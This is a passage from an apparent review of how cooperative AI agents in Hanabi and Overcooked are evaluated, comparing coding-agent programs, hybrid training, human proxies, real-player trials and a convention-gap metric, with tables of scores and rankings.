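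The explanation raised the agent's two-player average from 5.43 to 9.91, although the median stayed at zero. With three players, the averages were 14.38 and 14.62, a negligible difference given that each version played only 100 games. The agent's narrow three-player lead over human-regularised learning, which averaged 14.03, is uncertain for the same reason.

The published three-player prompt also mistakenly lists three clue tokens and eight lives among the game's components, instead of eight tokens and three lives. Later passages give the correct numbers. If the organisers used this text in the tests, the contradiction may have lowered the model's score.

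### Language models that write the player

DeepSeek-R1 had to reason about every move. The coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested in November 2026 instead write a program that plays Hanabi, and the program makes no further use of the language model. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running code. Each run went as follows:

1. The model received the rules, a description of what each player can see and do, and a template for the program. It had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code.
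2. It wrote a program and tested it in games between copies.
3. It recorded what it had tried, looked at the results and revised the program.
4. Within two hours, it chose the version that it expected to do best with partners written in other runs.

The model could not measure how well its program played with such partners. Its instructions described self-play as a check on competence and warned against private conventions. The researchers ran each model six times, wording the instructions differently each time so that two runs could not coordinate just by reacting to the same phrase. In a second condition, the model could also read the H-Group's Level 1 documentation, with worked examples.

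Revising the program helped weaker models most. In Hanabi without supplied conventions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6.98 in cross-play between runs when it wrote the program in a single response and 13.19 when it revised the program. The score of OpenAI's more capable GPT-6 Astra rose from 18.91 to 19.43 with revision.

The approach also worked in other games. Overcooked V2 is a version of the cooking game in which a player may be unable to see the current recipe. In each of the six standard layouts, the best coding agent had a much higher cross-play score than any earlier method tested. In one layout, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 211 across runs, while Other-Play averaged 62. In Yokai, players silently sort face-down cards by colour. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 in a nine-card version that requires memory. Pairs of people had averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

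### Two kinds of human-like partner

For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used two kinds of partner, the two-player AH2AC2 proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot. Members of the Hanabi community developed the bot to follow the H-Group conventions, and the researchers set it to Level 1. It averages 21.05 with a copy of itself. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero.

| Agent | Conventions supplied | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With AH2AC2 proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
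|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | No | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy self-play | No | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | No | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | No | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
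| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid (Astra) | Yes | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid (Fable) | Yes | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

High-entropy self-play rewards an agent for varying its moves during training, which discourages arbitrary conventions. It had the highest cross-play score between runs, 24.43, and the lowest score with the AH2AC2 proxies, 11.64. Its runs had settled on the same way of playing, which did not suit the proxies.

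Level-4 Off-Belief Learning and Claude Fable 5.1 without supplied conventions averaged 19.70 and 19.34 with the AH2AC2 proxies, a difference well within the margin of error. With the Will-Hanabi bot, they averaged 5.19 and 14.87. A reader could not have told from the AH2AC2 scores alone that Claude was the better partner for a player who follows the H-Group conventions.

The gap may come from how the two kinds of partner respond to hints that break the H-Group's rules. For example, an agent might say "red" to point out a new, playable card when the partner's oldest unhinted card is also red. A bot that applies the rules strictly could then play the oldest card and lose a life. The proxies' extra training for points may have made them more tolerant of such hints, though nobody seems to have tested this.

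One of the programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without the conventions treats some hinted cards as probably playable, but counts how often playing such a card loses the team a life. After one failure it relies on this assumption less, and after two it uses only the hints' literal content. This probably helps with a partner whose hints follow unfamiliar rules.

Supplying the conventions raised all four models' scores with the Will-Hanabi bot, by between 5.4 and 11.1 points. With the AH2AC2 proxies, two models improved and two got worse, and no change was larger than about two standard errors. The Will-Hanabi bot was set to follow exactly the Level 1 rules that the models had read. The proxies learned from players who use different parts of a larger collection of conventions, so a program that sticks to Level 1 may misread some of their hints.

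Excluding the two hybrids, the other 12 entries rank in a similar but far from identical order by their scores with the proxies and by their scores with the bot, with a Kendall's tau of 0.39. The two rankings order 20 pairs of entries differently, and nine of those pairs include level-4 Off-Belief Learning. Only games with people can show which partner is the better stand-in for them, since a person may be more flexible than a rule-following bot or less forgiving than a proxy.

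### The hybrid method

The programs follow written conventions well but score several points below trained networks in self-play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long series of moves. A network with memory can learn to do this over billions of steps, but it can't learn conventions directly from text.

Their hybrid method trains a network by self-play and uses one of the programs as a guide. In simplified notation, training reduces:

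Hybrid loss = self-play loss + λ × imitation loss

The self-play loss falls as the network earns more points. The imitation loss uses the formula from the AH2AC2 prediction test, but with the program's move in place of a person's. The researchers calculate it on positions from the network's own games, where the program can always supply a move. They set λ to 0.2, which lets the network choose a different move from the program's when doing so earns enough points.

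This method resembles the way the AH2AC2 organisers trained their proxies, but it uses a program written from a set of instructions instead of a clone of human players, and it needs no records of human games.

The version guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 21.75 with the AH2AC2 proxies and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot. It scored higher than the programs alone, which averaged 17.87 and 19.98, and higher than high-entropy self-play, which uses the same training algorithm without a program to guide it and averaged 11.64 and 4.41. The guided version also scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with a copy of itself.

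The hybrid's advantage over the programs alone shrinks in games with more than two players, which Chirra and colleagues tested only with the Will-Hanabi bot. With three players, the hybrid guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 22.91 and the programs alone averaged 22.72. With five players, the hybrid scored lower, averaging 20.03 against 20.91 for the programs alone.

Written conventions also restored the finesse, which clones of human players had tended to lose. In three-player games, players had a chance to use a simple finesse on less than 0.4% of turns. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra completed the finesse in 32% of these cases when the model had read the conventions, and in none when it had not. The Will-Hanabi bot completed it in 48%.

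### What the models already knew

A language model may have read about Hanabi before anyone gives it the conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested this with 12 questions about the Level 1 rules and 12 worked examples, which another language model marked:

| Model | Recalling the rules | Applying them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 69% |
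| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 75% |

The rows marked "No" in the main table therefore do not show how these models play without any knowledge of the conventions. The code Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in that condition uses the word "chop", the H-Group's name for the card a player will normally discard next. Some of its lead over Off-Belief Learning when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot may well come from knowledge of the conventions.

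Where the agent learned these conventions doesn't matter if the aim is to build a good partner for people who use them. But it does matter for a claim that the model worked out a compatible way to play from the rules alone, and for AH2AC2's attempt to limit how much human data each entrant uses.

Chirra and colleagues have better evidence against memorisation in Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard layouts, yet its programs scored higher in cross-play than all the earlier methods tested. Coding agents also did well in two layouts the researchers had just designed. A comparable test in Hanabi would give the models newly invented conventions and a partner that follows them.

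### Why the two sets of scores do not match

The hybrid's 21.75 looks like a new record on AH2AC2, just above the 21.04 from 2025. However, the two papers report different results even for the same kinds of agent:

| | Dizdarević and colleagues | Chirra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player proxies, self-play | 22.55 and 22.97 | 23.80 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4, with proxies | 21.04 | 19.70 |

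These gaps are too large to be sampling error. Scoring rules do not explain them either, since both papers give zero when a team loses all its lives. A more generous rule would also have raised both scores, but one rose and the other fell. Chirra and colleagues averaged four trained copies of the Off-Belief Learning agent, but the reported standard error suggests that the copies differed by only a few tenths of a point. A different version of the proxies, or a different way of choosing moves from their probabilities, could explain both changes. The 2026 paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

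It also does not say how the researchers got access to the proxies. They tested 112 two-player agents in about 459,000 games, far more than a normal entry allows, so they must have had some other arrangement. Until someone tests both sets of agents under the same conditions, the hybrid's lead over the other agents in its own table is much better evidence than its lead over the 2025 leaderboard.

### Other tests of language models in Hanabi

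*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models from 2025 or earlier that chose each move directly, as DeepSeek-R1 had done on AH2AC2. They mostly played with copies of themselves, in ten games at each team size from two to five players. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points.

These scores are not comparable with AH2AC2's because teams kept their points after losing all their lives. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games with a simple prompt, compared with 5.43 on AH2AC2. The scoring rule could account for most of that gap. For example, DeepSeek-R1's AH2AC2 mean would fit with surviving 30% of its games and averaging 18 points in them. If its teams averaged 10 points in the other games before losing their last life, letting them keep those points would have raised its mean to 12.4. The partners and prompts also differed.

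Ramesh and colleagues found that models had trouble keeping track of the cards. One prompt listed every identity each card could still have. Another left the models to work this out and pass notes to themselves from turn to turn. Four of the strongest models scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower with the second prompt. A program can track the possible identities without errors, which may be one reason coding agents do better. Their highest self-play score, 21.93, is well above Ramesh and colleagues' best two-player result, about 17.5, even though Chirra and colleagues gave no points for lost games.

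Ramesh and colleagues also tested one combination of models, teaming a single copy of xAI's Grok 3 Mini with copies of OpenAI's o4-mini. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams scored about 13. These models seem to have had few private conventions that could conflict, unlike the SAD agents, whose scores collapsed when they changed partners. However, this was a small test of only two models.

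## Hanabi agents tested with real people

The AH2AC2 proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot give different results about which agents make good partners, and only games with people can settle the question. Several studies have run such games. None used the AH2AC2 proxies, but they tested some of the same kinds of agent, including Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and a best response to a clone.

### piKL3 and a best response to a clone

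Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built two agents from about 240,000 two-player games on Board Game Arena. Both start from a behavioural clone of the site's players. One agent, BR-BC, is an ordinary best response to that clone. The other, piKL3, adds search in three steps:

1. **Build better practice partners.** A search program plays 250,000 games while staying close to the clone, and a new network learns to imitate them. The program's freedom to depart from the clone varies, so the network learns to play at several levels of skill.
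2. **Train a best response to those partners.** A small penalty discourages moves that the clone considers unlikely.
3. **Search again during real games.** Before each move, the agent simulates 5,000 continuations and looks for serious mistakes in the move it was about to make.

The searches in steps 1 and 3 weigh each move as follows:

Weight of a move = its probability under a reference policy × e^(expected further points ÷ λ)

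Suppose the reference policy gives a hint a probability of 70% and a play 30%, and the search estimates 10 more points after the hint and 11 after the play. The play then has 1.17 times the weight of the hint if λ is 1, but less than half the hint's weight if λ is 10. A higher λ therefore keeps the agent closer to the reference policy.

### Games with strangers

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people through Reddit, Board Game Arena's forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels. Each played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts came from a well-known Discord group and had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

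Every player, human or agent, had a random username, and the researchers switched off chat. The agents waited before moving because always answering instantly would have revealed that they were programs, and they waited longer when they rated no move clearly above the others. Teams that lost all three lives scored zero.

| Recruits' own description of their level | People | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
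|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| **All** | **56** | **14.54** | **16.73** | **17.18** |

Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts. The overall averages are weak evidence for this, because each has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the averages are independent, neither agent's lead is as large as 1.5 times its standard error.

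The evidence favours the agents more strongly among the 42 recruits who did not call themselves experts. With these recruits, the human experts averaged 11.7 points, BR-BC 16.7 and piKL3 16.5, and both agents' leads are more than two standard errors. With the 14 self-described experts, the human experts did better than either agent. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because experts can quickly recognise one another's conventions, and because few experts play on the site that supplied the training games.

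piKL3 and BR-BC scored too similarly to tell which was better. Over the 56 games, piKL3 scored 25 more points in total, and 20 of those seem to come from a single newcomer's game.

In a second trial, expert players alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 a point. They averaged 21.21 points with BR-BC and 22.23 with piKL3, and had perfect games 23% and 32% of the time. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097 and 0.058). Both averages are well above those of the self-described experts in the first trial, perhaps because the players in the second had several games to learn how each agent plays.

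Scores with people also depend heavily on who plays. The Board Game Arena games averaged 15.88 points, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for human pairs on hanab.live. The two-player games used to build the AH2AC2 proxies averaged 23.09, so an agent tested with those proxies has a much more successful partner than it would usually find among strangers.

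### Whether artificial partners gave the same order

Hu and colleagues had also tested their agents in games with the artificial partners used in training:

| | Artificial training partner | 56 strangers | Experts, repeated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-BC | 23.19 | 16.73 | 21.21 |
| piKL3 | 22.99 to 23.34 | 17.18 | 22.23 |

The piKL3 figures in the first column are for the agent before the final search step, playing with partners at different skill settings. The two agents scored almost the same with artificial partners, so there was barely a ranking to check against the human trials. The comparison also wasn't fair, because each agent played with its own training partner instead of both playing with the same partners. Both agents scored about six points lower with strangers than with artificial partners, so the artificial scores were a poor guide to how well they would do with strangers.

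*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier results for two agents, Other-Play and a version of SAD. In cross-play between runs of the same method, Other-Play averaged 22.5 points and SAD averaged 21.1. With people, they averaged 15.8 and 9.2, so Other-Play's lead grew from 1.4 points to 6.6. Each person played only one game with each agent, and the games used only two shuffles of the deck.

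A much larger comparison produced a different order. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play with two agents each, drawn at random from eight. They played four games with each agent, and the first was for practice. The researchers had already paired the agents with one another and with other programs:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other kinds of AI agent |
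|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.90 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play | 23.13 | 16.13 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.43 | 14.82 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.17 | 13.54 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 21.27 | 12.54 |
| SmartBot (rule-based) | 23.29 | 10.39 |
| HolmesBot (rule-based) | 20.68 | 6.20 |
| Random moves | 1.18 | 1.64 |

Other-Play and Any-Play (which resembles Fictitious Co-Play) did best with other kinds of AI agent, but both scored lower with people than the Off-Belief Learning agents did. The pool of AI agents included several trained by methods related to Other-Play, which may have raised Other-Play's average. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that results from a different pool could have matched the results with people more or less closely.

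Off-Belief Learning also scored higher than Other-Play with the AH2AC2 proxies, as it did with people. This is encouraging for the use of proxies built from human games, but it is a single comparison, and the two studies used different trained copies of Other-Play.

### Which partners people preferred

Scores also don't measure whether people want to keep playing with an agent. In the 2021 study, 29 people played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, without knowing which was which. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in score, but when participants compared the agents directly, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player.

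Some participants preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with Other-Play. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference:

| Participant | Total over three games with Other-Play | Total over three games with SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

Most of the dislike of Other-Play came from experienced players, while novices rated the two agents about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner.

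Differences in players' experience may explain why the 2025 study found similar teamwork ratings for SmartBot and Other-Play. In 2021, 19 of the 29 participants counted as experts. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. Average ratings, like average scores, can hide such differences between players.

In the 2025 study, the correlation between a team's score and the person's teamwork rating was 0.20 with the random agent excluded, so differences in score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The Off-Belief Learning agents were among the highest rated, which shows that people do not always prefer hand-written rules to learned play.

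Siu and colleagues argue that an agent's average score with other AI agents predicts its ratings better than its score with people does, but the evidence is mixed. Self-play scores correlated with ratings more strongly than human-play scores did when the random agent was included (0.45 against 0.35), but less strongly when it was left out (0.17 against 0.20). Scores from cross-play between runs of one method had a slightly higher correlation than human-play scores, at 0.23, but that figure covers only the learned agents. Eight agents are also very few for working out what people like in an agent.

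Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, which gives more direct evidence of what bothered them. In 43% of the cases where they marked a card the agent had played, the agent had enough information to predict that the card would fail. Such plays made up around 1% of turns or less in games between AI agents. A few obvious errors can apparently lower a person's opinion of a partner a lot, even if they lose the team few points on average.

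*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* offers a more systematic way to record these opinions. Its Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve", which people rate from 1 to 6. The students who tested the scale with Hanabi rated another person 4.1 on average, the rule-based agent Piers 3.7, and Rainbow, which had learned to play by practising with Piers, 2.4.

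After the games but before the questionnaire, the students found out whether a partner was human. This could have lowered the ratings of both agents, but it does not explain the 1.3-point difference between them. Practising with an artificial partner had evidently not taught Rainbow to play in a way that people found cooperative.

On a second questionnaire, about the sense of being a team, the students rated Piers almost as highly as a human partner, and the difference was not significant. They rated their own contribution nearly the same with all three partners (4.5 with a person, 4.7 with Piers and 4.6 with Rainbow), so asking people how well they themselves cooperated would be of little use for ranking agents.

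AH2AC2's leaderboard would not show that people dislike an agent, though that dislike can eventually affect scores too. One participant in the 2021 study, after Other-Play had ignored several hints, said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Someone who has given up may stop giving careful hints or refuse to play again. Siu and colleagues note in the 2025 study that models trained on human games probably do not capture this loss of trust, so a proxy may keep cooperating with an agent that a person would have abandoned.

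### The convention gap

Scores and ratings show whether a partnership worked, but not whether the players understood more from each other's hints than the literal content. Fukushima and colleagues proposed the convention gap in September 2026 to examine this:

Convention gap = average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate

The prediction assumes a literal reading of the hints. In the paper's example, hints have shown that a card is a red or blue 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile.

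Eight unseen cards fit the hints: a red 2, a red 3, a red 4, a red 5, a blue 2, two blue 4s and a blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s can be played now. The other five would fail, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If plays like this one actually failed 20% of the time (an invented figure), their convention gap would be +42.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for human pairs on hanab.live, for people paired with AI agents in a 2017 study, and for pairs of rule-based agents. They then applied it to five levels of Off-Belief Learning agents, each playing with a copy of itself. The gaps below come from unrounded figures:

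| Who played the card | Partner | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People | AI agents, all three | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based agents | Rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
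| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | Copy | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | Copy | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | Copy | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | Copy | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | Copy | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The 2017 study tested three agents, called Outer, Intentional and Full. Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a specific action from the person, and Full also interprets the person's hints as prompts for specific actions. People took similar risks with all three agents, but their plays failed much more often with Outer. When a person played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with each of the others.

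The 2017 study randomly assigned an agent to each game, and the difference between Outer and the other two agents also appears among people who played with more than one. This is good evidence that the partner's way of hinting matters. The overall figure of +16.4 is less representative, because two of the 228 participants made 53% of the plays. Giving every participant equal weight lowers it to +14.6.

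The rise across the Off-Belief Learning levels fits the method, in which each level infers more from hints than the level below it. The higher levels played cards that looked riskier if the hints were taken literally, but they failed less often than level 1.

### What the gap does not measure

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends towards zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. A gap that stays away from zero means that at least one of these conditions fails, but it does not show that the players share a convention. A partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also makes hinted cards safer than they look, and in simulations this preference alone produced gaps of up to 15.5 points.

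An agent can also have a large gap without playing as people do. Off-Belief Learning uses no human games, yet its level-4 agent has a gap of +19.9. Another level-4 agent scored very poorly with the Will-Hanabi bot, so these agents evidently interpreted hints differently from the H-Group.

An agent that plays only cards certain to succeed has a gap of zero whatever its partner does. The overall gap can also be close to zero because positive and negative gaps cancel out. When a level-1 Off-Belief Learning agent played with a level-5 agent, the gap on the level-1 agent's plays was +0.1 points overall but −19.5 points for cards that no hint had pointed to.

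The gap is also not a measure of players' skill. Full had a gap of +16.9 points on its own plays but failed 15.4% of the time, while Intentional had a gap of zero and almost never failed.

The figure for human pairs comes from logged games, in which players may have chatted or picked up information in other ways that the logs don't show. It also covers only finished games, and Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which could make the finished games look better than usual. Leaving out the unfinished games does not seem to have inflated the result here, since the gap in those games was slightly larger, at +28.5 points.

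### Using the gap to check a human proxy

The averages that the AH2AC2 organisers used to compare their proxies with people do not show whether risky plays succeed. Researchers could use the convention gap to add this with little extra work, because the proxies can already play with copies of themselves. They could calculate the proxies' predicted and observed failure rates and compare them with those of the people in the AH2AC2 records. They should use those records instead of the +26.2 figure, because that figure comes from less successful games.

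Separating plays by how many hints had pointed to the card would help. Human pairs sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed to, and these plays failed 22% of the time, compared with a predicted 69%. A proxy that had lost the finesse might almost never make such plays, or might fail at them more often, even if its overall gap looked normal.

Games between copies of a proxy cannot show whether it uses the same conventions as people, because two copies that share a different convention could have the same gap. To test this, researchers would need to pair people at random with either a proxy or another person, without telling them which, and calculate the gap separately for each player. If the proxy gives hints as people do, its partner's plays should succeed about as often as they would with a human partner. If it understands people's hints, its own plays should succeed about as often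 as a person's would.

Plays of unhinted cards would be especially informative here. When people played with the three AI agents from 2017, 84% of these plays failed, more than the predicted 72%, possibly because people saw signals that the agents had not intended. People made about one such play every 2.6 games, so collecting 100 would take roughly 260 games, but a difference as large as that between 22% and 84% would become clear much sooner.

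## Overcooked agents tested with both proxies and people

Many studies of the cooking game Overcooked test the same agents with artificial partners and then with real players. They therefore allow more comparisons between the two than the Hanabi studies, where such comparisons are scattered.

The research version simplifies a commercial video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. On each step, a player moves in one of four directions, stays still or uses whatever is in front of them. Both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has to give the other hints about it. They do have to work out, without talking, who does which job and who gives way.

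Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced this version and the five kitchens, or layouts, that most later studies use:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space where the players easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player their own area, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving point.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so the players need to walk in compatible directions.
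- Forced Coordination separates the players so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop where it is faster to pass onions across the central counter than to carry them around.

Carroll and colleagues also released their code, and later researchers have reused their recorded games and web interface. People can learn the game in a few practice rounds, and training an agent takes hours. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Patrick Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked.

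### The original design

The 2019 study set the pattern for many later ones:

1. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing online. They discarded games that scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone, which left 12 to 17 games per layout.
2. They split each layout's games at random into two groups and trained a behavioural clone on each. One clone served as a training partner. The other, called H_Proxy, stood in for a person in tests.
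3. They trained an agent as a best response to the first clone and tested it with H_Proxy.
4. They then tested agents with 60 people.

The two clones learned from separate games, so an agent gains nothing from a quirk of its training partner unless H_Proxy has the same quirk. But the clones shared a network design and learned from the same group of players, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the clones probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person. They also trained five versions of each clone and picked a pair by hand so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher than the training clone, reasoning that a clone usually plays worse than the person it imitates.

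When paired with H_Proxy, the best-response agent did better than an agent trained by self-play and one trained within a small population of agents. Those two struggled even to match the score of the training clone.

Each of the 60 people played all five layouts with one type of agent, for 400 steps per layout. The best response scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller with people than with H_Proxy, but it was statistically significant overall (p = 0.01 against self-play).

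That result depends partly on which games the researchers counted. They removed 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the difference from self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). A cloned proxy is unlikely to behave this way, because it learned from people who were trying to score.

The best-response agent ranked above both rivals with H_Proxy and with people, so the two tests agree on two of the three pairs of agents. Kendall's tau is therefore 1 if the other two agents also kept their order and 0.33 if they swapped. However, the agents were not quite identical in the two tests, because the researchers improved the training settings after the human trial and updated only the results with H_Proxy.

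### Four recent comparisons

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested the same agents with artificial partners and with people. Each introduced a new method.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that keeps estimating its partner's type and adjusts during the game. The researchers used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders, to compare TALENTS with two other agents. One was GAMMA, which trains with partners produced by a generative model, and the other was an ordinary best response to a population of agents.

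Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained an agent called SBC with partners that lose points for coming near randomly chosen states. Each partner has to find another way to do the task, so the agent encounters a variety of routes and habits.

In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Beiwen Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o write and revise a player as a set of if-then rules. The full version predicts what its partner will do and uses the prediction to choose its own action. For a second version, GPT-4o reasoned about the partner while writing the rules, but the player doesn't use the prediction to choose its action. A third version leaves out prediction.

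Patrick Zhang and colleagues trained their agent, CECP, with varied partners in many automatically generated kitchens. It had never trained in the standard layouts, while most of its rivals had trained separately in each one.

| | TALENTS | SBC | Policy tree | CECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test partners | 12 trained agents with set preferences | Clone of human players | Five trained agents and a clone | Clone of human players |
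| People | 119 | 40 | 20 | 73 |
| Agents tested with both | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Layouts with people | 3, one per person | 5, all for each person | 5 | 2, one per person |
| Play with each agent | One four-minute round | 60 seconds per layout | Two 400-step games | One 200-step game |
| First with artificial partners | TALENTS | SBC | Second version, narrowly | CECP |
| First with people | TALENTS | SBC | Full version | CECP |
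| Kendall's tau | 0.33 or 1 | −0.43 to 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 to 1 |

Only the policy tree study gives a complete ranking in both tests. With artificial partners, the full version averaged 153.6 over all layouts and both starting positions, the second version 155.0 and the third 145.1. With people, the full version came first in every layout, followed by the second version and then the third. One of the three pairs changed order, so tau is 0.33, but that pair differed by only 1.4 points with artificial partners.

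The other values are ranges because the studies show most of their scores only in graphs. SBC came first of seven agents with both kinds of partner, so the two rankings agree on six of the 21 pairs. Tau could still range from (6 − 15) / 21 = −0.43, if the other six agents finished in exactly opposite orders, to 1, if they finished in the same order.

In all four studies, the researchers' own agent came first with people. Researchers are more likely to publish a method that wins, and they usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Kang and colleagues tuned SBC separately for each layout. One of its rivals, Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), trains with partners that earn a bonus for behaving differently from one another. In Asymmetric Advantages, MEP averaged 40 points with a copy of itself, while plain self-play averaged 500. An agent that plays this badly would probably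 score poorly with any partner, so its position in both rankings is weak evidence of how well proxies predict people.

The same study has partial results for the agents that did not place first. The averages below cover all five layouts and omit one agent because its delivery count is unavailable. E3T trains with partners that sometimes move at random, and FCP stands for Fictitious Co-Play.

| Agent | Cross-play between runs | Deliveries per game with people |
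|---|---|---|
| SBC | 278.6 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 223.8 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 153.8 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153.4 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126.4 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 107.6 | 2.1 |

Seven pairs of agents rank in the same order in both columns, seven rank in opposite orders, and one is tied on deliveries, so tau is zero. However, the delivery counts seem to cover only what the agent did, because some agents have more items "received" than "passed", which would be impossible if the counts covered both players. An agent that fills pots while the person delivers would therefore look worse than it is. Still, the table gives no reason to expect cross-play to predict how these agents share the work with people.

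The studies also asked participants to rate their partners. Kang and colleagues' participants rated SBC highest for coordination, and human-SBC pairs collided less often per delivery. Participants rated CECP as more adaptive than its rivals, less frustrating, and less likely to get in the way. TALENTS had significantly higher ratings for trust and fluency than the ordinary best response. It also scored significantly higher than GAMMA in the game, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between the two in these ratings.

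### A comparison with complete rankings

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, provide the most useful comparison because they published complete rankings. They tested five agents with people, a cloned human proxy, agents trained by self-play, and a new set of artificial partners that they had designed. The agents included COLE, which trains with a growing population of partners, and HSP, whose training partners have hidden preferences:

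| Layout and test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Tau with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| Cloned proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 |
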